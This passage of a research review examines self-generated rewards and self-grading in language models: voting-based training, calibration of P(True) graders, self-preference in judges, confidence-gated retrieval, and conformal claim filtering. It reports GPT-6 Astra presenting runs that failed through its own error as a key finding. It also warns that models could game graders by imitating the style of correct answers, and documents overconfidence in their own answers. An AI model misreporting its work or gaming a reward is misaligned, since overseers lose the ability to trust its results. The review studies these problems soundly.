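Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base with voting and with true answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of a single answer on MATH500 rose by 23.7 points with voting and 26.2 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority among 64 answers rose by 2.6 points with voting and 9.9 with true answers. Voting mainly taught the model to give, on the first try, the answer that would usually have won a majority vote before training.

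### Does the collapse break the condition?

The collapse doesn't contradict these measurements, because they cover only early training. The main training run lasted 26 steps of 256 problems, less than a quarter of its dataset, and the analysis stops at step 20. Wilson and colleagues warn that errors might accumulate when a model sees the same problems repeatedly, but models can also collapse before any problem repeats. In the scaling study's fastest runs, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps of 32 problems, so even the longest of these runs had covered only about 6,200 of the 17,000 problems.

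Batch size may explain part of the difference. Wilson and colleagues estimated, for three models, how large a batch must be before the part of the true update shared across problems outweighs the part specific to each problem. The threshold was 37 to 66 problems. The runs that collapsed fastest used smaller batches and updated the model after every problem, so errors could not cancel within an update. In a study by He and colleagues, such small updates sped up collapse.

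The experiment in which Wang and colleagues hid the wrong votes is harder to reconcile with the errors canceling completely. If the errors had kept canceling, hiding the wrong votes should have made little difference, so the errors had probably started to reinforce one another by then. Wilson and colleagues saw a slight sign of this early on, when the average cosine between the errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the true updates. None of these studies tested this directly by measuring how well the errors aligned during a collapse.

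The condition also doesn't explain which rewards last longest. Self-certainty has related errors from the start, but in the scaling study it deteriorated about as slowly as voting.

### From math answers to factual claims

A biography has no final answer to vote on. A program could count votes for each claim and average them, but the average would reward the model for leaving out its less certain claims, just as average self-grades did when used with preference pairs. Certainty rewards can be computed for any text, but in a biography they would favor predictable wording, including stock phrases and repetition.

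Voting can't correct a false belief that appears in most samples. If six of eight sampled biographies contain a myth, training pushes the other two toward it. With external labels, a biography that left out the myth would score higher than one that repeated it.

The cancellation of errors may also help less with facts than with math. Errors about birthdays might well cancel, since each concerns one person. But learning one person's birthday doesn't help with another's, whereas math problems share methods. The correct updates would then have less in common, and training would need larger batches for them to outweigh the errors. A reward that overrates dates would err systematically, like the labels flipped according to length. Wilson and colleagues expect self-generated labels to fail on widely shared misconceptions.

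Evidence from tests of knowledge is limited. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 0.2 points, while training with answer keys raised it by 2.6. On ScienceQA, one of the 12 tests used by Lu and colleagues, no method, including training with answer keys, changed any model's accuracy by more than two points. All of these models had trained on math, so the results show only that better reasoning brought little new knowledge.

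Yang and colleagues give an example from outside math in which a model assigned loan applicants to credit ranges whose boundaries were often unclear. Training on 500 labeled cases gave the baseline score, which they set to 100. Adding 1,000 unlabeled cases lowered the score to 97 with either majority voting or an entropy reward. Two methods that used the labeled cases to filter the votes raised it to 111 and 114.

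Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses these rewards on long factual texts. Reinforcement learning for such texts usually relies on outside evidence, as in the work of Li and colleagues and in the two methods that *Only Say What You Know* uses for comparison.

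## Self-grades in use: against other graders, as filters and for deciding what to check

A self-grade costs about as much as a grade from another model, and both cost less than an external label. Self-grading therefore has an advantage over grading by another model only if a model has information about its own errors that other models lack.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this on questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. Models answered in free text, and a judge with the answer key marked each response right or wrong. Other models then learned from these records to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a response was correct. Their confidence is the probability they assign to "yes", so the method is P(True) with training on external labels.

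Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B each learned to grade their own responses and the other's. Qwen was better at grading both sets of responses. It also answered more MMLU questions correctly (72%, compared with Llama's 66%), so the ability to answer the questions mattered more for grading than having written the response.

To remove Qwen's advantage, the researchers hid the responses, so the graders had to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because always predicting success would have been right about 66% of the time. Neither grader had learned much, so there was little room for a difference between them. Kadavath and colleagues found some self-knowledge in a similar test, but the effect was also small.

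### One grader for many models

If models know little about themselves that other models don't, one grader can learn from the records of many models. Xiao, Patil and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, with about 10,000 responses from each. The table compares this general grader with the graded model's own untrained P(True) and with a Qwen3-8B trained only on the graded model's record. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were not among the eight.

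| Model graded | Own P(True): ECE / AUROC | Trained on its record: ECE / AUROC | General grader: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.200 / 0.584 | – | 0.025 / 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.042 / 0.643 | 0.026 / 0.853 | 0.017 / 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.074 / 0.861 | 0.022 / 0.876 | 0.029 / 0.877 |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 0.035 / 0.835 | 0.021 / 0.867 |

An 8-billion-parameter model graded Llama-3-70B's answers far better than Llama-3-70B did. However, the smaller model had learned from about 80,000 labelled responses, while Llama's P(True) had no such training. The last row is a fairer comparison because Qwen3-8B grades its own answers in both cases. Adding other models' records improved its grading, but also gave it eight times as many examples.

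Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, is an exception, because its untrained P(True) ranked its answers almost as well as the trained graders did. Training mainly improved its calibration, so labels may improve the ranking less when a model already grades its answers well.

The question, the chosen option and the wording of the response each made the general grader more accurate. The model's identity mattered less. When the grader was given the question and the chosen option but not the wording, removing the model's name lowered the AUROC from 0.852 to 0.847. Relying on wording is a risk if the grades are used as rewards, because a model could learn to write in the style of correct answers without answering more questions correctly.

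The grader's ranking also carried over to new questions better than its calibration did. On TriviaQA, the MMLU-trained grader had the same AUROC as a grader trained on TriviaQA, 0.896, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained grader. Recalibrating the MMLU-trained grader on 5% of the TriviaQA data, or roughly 700 labelled answers, lowered its ECE to 0.031.

Self-knowledge seems limited outside factual questions too. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would behave in a certain way, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees. When the questions included details of the test items, the other models' combined answers predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its own answer did.

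### Confidence in an answer presented as its own

A model might still judge its own work fairly without any special knowledge of it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this by presenting the same answer as coming from either the model or the user in the conversation. They asked for the model's confidence as P(True), as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high".

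On average, six open models tested on MMLU were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. Confidence rose by 0.158 when measured by P(True), 0.181 when stated as a percentage and 0.268 when stated as a phrase. Expected calibration error (ECE) also rose, by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The effect ranged from 0.015 for Llama-3.1-70B's percentages to 0.461 for Qwen3-30B's phrases. GPT-5.2's confidence also rose, by 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222 on the same three measures.

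An answer counts as the model's "own" here if it was presented that way. A program inserted each of the four options in turn, including ones the model would not have chosen. Three quarters of the options were therefore wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. The four confidences should add up to 1, but they added up to between 2.0 and 3.2 for answers presented as the model's own, and between 1.4 and 2.4 for answers presented as the user's. Models were also more confident in answers presented as their own on questions without listed options, though the difference was usually smaller. On open-ended MMLU questions, the average increase in confidence was between 0.075 and 0.196.

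Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the request for a percentage asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. Still, the results from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues show that anyone who uses self-grades can reduce overconfidence by presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. The study doesn't report AUROC, so it doesn't show whether this also helps find errors.

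### Do models prefer their own work?

Models can show a related bias when they compare their own answers with others'. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, on medical questions, every model tested ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found self-preference in all the vision-language models it tested.

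Other studies find a more mixed pattern. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 had almost no bias, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' outputs over its own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared ten judges' raw scores. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than others' work, while Qwen3.6-35B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the study controlled for other differences.

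One such difference is how hard the question is for the judge. A model that can't solve a problem may prefer its own wrong answer because it can't recognize the error, and it might prefer a similar model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by comparing judges with models of similar ability. After this correction, the measured self-preference almost vanished on a set of math problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant amount on MMLU.

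Strong recent models can also overlook errors in their own work on longer tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe an error that GPT-6 Astra didn't notice in an earlier round. The model set the token limit for an experiment too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models in the experiment.

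Self-preference does less harm when every candidate comes from the same model, as in most of the experiments on preference training, because adding the same bonus to every score doesn't change the ranking. It matters when the alternative is a human correction or another model's answer, because the model may then reject the better text.

### Deciding when to look something up

Self-grades can be useful without replacing labels, for example to decide where outside evidence is most needed. Xie and colleagues used them to decide when Qwen3-4B should consult documents for a trivia question. The model first answers from memory and grades its answer with P(True). If the confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves documents, the model answers again, and the system returns whichever answer has the higher confidence.

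The table shows the share of questions looked up and the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for the original model and for the version with supervised fine-tuning:

| Threshold | Original: looked up / gain | Fine-tuned: looked up / gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.0% / 9.09 | 1.6% / 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 29.0% / 10.24 | 57.6% / 18.75 |
| 0.9 | 30.6% / 10.62 | 83.5% / 19.66 |
| Always look up | 100% / 17.77 | 100% / 19.75 |

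With a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model got 95% of the possible gain while looking up 58% of the questions. Looking up the same number at random would have gained about 11.4 points on average, so choosing by self-grade added about 7 points.

The original model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 hardly changed how often it looked things up. It still chose well, gaining 9.09 points by looking up 25% of the questions, about twice as much as it would have gained by choosing them at random. When each model looked up about 20% of the questions, the fine-tuned one did only slightly better, so the main benefit of calibration here was control over the number of lookups.

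A system that uses self-grades to decide what to look up can tolerate errors in them, because its answers still draw on outside documents. An unnecessary lookup only wastes time, but a confident mistake is more serious because the system never checks it.

### When nearly every score is high

Another use is to accept a model's confident decisions automatically and send the rest to a person. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* with seven models that marked students' science answers. Each model decided whether an answer met one requirement of the marking scheme, and its confidence referred to that decision.

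Self-reported confidence was the best calibrated of the three signals, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five samples and 0.235 for token probabilities. Agreement among samples had been the most reliable signal for claims in biographies, but a yes-or-no verdict leaves much less room for variation, and all five samples agreed in 89.5% of cases.

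Also, 86% of the self-reported and token-probability scores were above 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 would send very few verdicts to a person. A threshold of 0.8 isn't strict enough either. The models' verdicts were right about 75% of the time, so even if every verdict scored below 0.8 were wrong, which is the best case for the filter, only about 87% (0.75/0.86) of those above it would be right.

The threshold can be raised only one more step. The models reported confidence from 1 to 10, which was rescaled to 0 to 1. Only a 9 or a 10 ends up above 0.8, so a stricter threshold would accept only the 10s. Agreement between samples offers even less choice, because 89.5% of verdicts had full agreement and no threshold can separate them. Overall accuracy was about 74%, so at least a sixth of these unanimous verdicts must have been wrong.

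Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured what share of verdicts a system could accept while keeping the error rate among those accepted to 10%. When confidence was estimated by sampling, the average share was at most 0.4% for any dataset and group of models. With self-reported confidence, it ranged from 0.5% for small models marking long chemistry answers to 31% for large models on one short-answer dataset. The AUROC of self-reported confidence was 0.57 to 0.64, too low for any threshold to separate right verdicts from wrong ones well.

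### Filtering claims with a guarantee

For long texts, the equivalent is to remove doubtful claims. CURE, for instance, keeps only claims whose confidence passes a threshold. Conformal prediction, which the filters for claims about images also used, can provide a guarantee for such a threshold. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a version by Mohri and Hashimoto that drops claims from long answers.

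Suppose the goal is for at least 80% of filtered biographies to contain no false claims. The procedure is as follows:

1. Someone checks the claims in 19 biographies by the same model and notes the highest confidence of any false claim in each. A biography without false claims gets 0.
2. A program sorts the 19 values from lowest to highest.
3. The threshold is the value in position (19 + 1) × 0.8 = 16. In new biographies, the filter keeps only claims with a higher confidence.

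In an invented example, the last five values in the sorted list are 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. The 16th value is 0.75, so the filter keeps claims above 0.75. This works because the value for a new biography from the same source as the others is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions when added to the list. In at least 16 of the 20 cases, that value is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes every false claim.

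Only the false claim with the highest confidence score in each biography matters, so the checker can label claims in descending order of confidence and stop at the first false one.

This filter keeps four of the ten claims about Marie Curie and Lise Meitner in the first section's table. All four are about Curie and have confidence 0.9. One of them, that she died in Paris, is false, so her biography is one of the failures that the guarantee allows. The filter removes all five claims about Meitner, although three are true, and her empty biography counts as a success because it contains no errors. A guarantee of 90% would use the 18th value, 0.90, and the filter would then remove every claim about Curie too. The filter can meet its guarantee even when the grader is guessing, but it then has to delete most of the text.

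The guarantee makes several assumptions, and each can fail:

- New answers must resemble the labelled ones. The guarantee no longer applies if users start asking about other subjects or further training changes the model.
- The labels must be right. If the checker misses false claims, the threshold will be too low.
- The 80% is an average over all answers. It could consist of 95% for famous people and 65% for obscure ones.
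- The 80% is also an average over possible labelled sets. With 19 biographies, the true success rate of the chosen threshold has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. With 500, it falls to about 2.

A method called Learn-Then-Test deals with the last problem. For each candidate threshold, it uses the labelled data to test the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and it accepts only thresholds for which it can reject that hypothesis. This controls the chance of choosing a threshold with too high an error rate, although the labelled answers must still resemble the new ones.

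Jiang and colleagues use Learn-Then-Test to make claims less specific instead of deleting them. When asked for the largest city in the United States, a model might answer Los Angeles in some samples and New York or Chicago in others. If the method groups Los Angeles with New York, it can replace "Los Angeles" with "a coastal city", which is true and still informative. After this rewriting, a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a difficult set of questions, but its answers became vaguer.

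### How many labels an audit needs

All these uses need occasional checks against external labels. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that model-based judging, data filtering and retrieval commonly rely on confidence scores that nobody has verified. The checks can be fairly small if the miscalibration is large.

Suppose a grader gives a group of claims a confidence of 0.9, but only 80% of them are true. An auditor checks a random sample of n claims from this group and raises an alarm if too many are false. The auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the grader is right and wants an 80% chance of detecting the problem. The usual approximation gives

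n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% and 0.842 to the 80%. Smaller errors require many more labels:

| True accuracy of claims graded 0.9 | Labels for an 80% chance of detection | Labels for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 70 | about 130 |
| 85% | about 250 | about 470 |
| 88% | about 1,500 | about 2,600 |

A sample of 100 is convenient for the first row. If the auditor raises an alarm at 16 or more false claims, exact calculation gives a 4% chance of a false alarm and an 87% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 80%.

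These numbers assume that the sampled claims are independent, but claims from the same answer usually aren't. If an audit takes 25 claims from each answer and errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 3.4 times as many labels. Taking one claim from each of 100 answers avoids this increase.

The labels also have to be more accurate than the grader. Suppose an automatic checker gives the wrong verdict on 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A grader that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right only 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and it will fail the audit of 100 claims about three times in four.

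Checking how well the scores rank claims takes more labels than checking accuracy at a single confidence level. In a sample of 80 true and 20 false claims drawn from the whole range of scores, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the true value could easily be as low as 0.58 or as high as 0.82.

An audit's results also apply only to the kinds of claims in the sample and the version of the model that wrote and graded them. Checking dates and places separately takes a full sample of each. If self-grades serve as a training reward, the audits have to continue during training, with new claims each time. Twenty audits, each with a 4% false-alarm rate, have a 56% chance of at least one false alarm. The auditor therefore needs a stricter limit for each audit, and more labels to keep the same chance of detecting a real decline.
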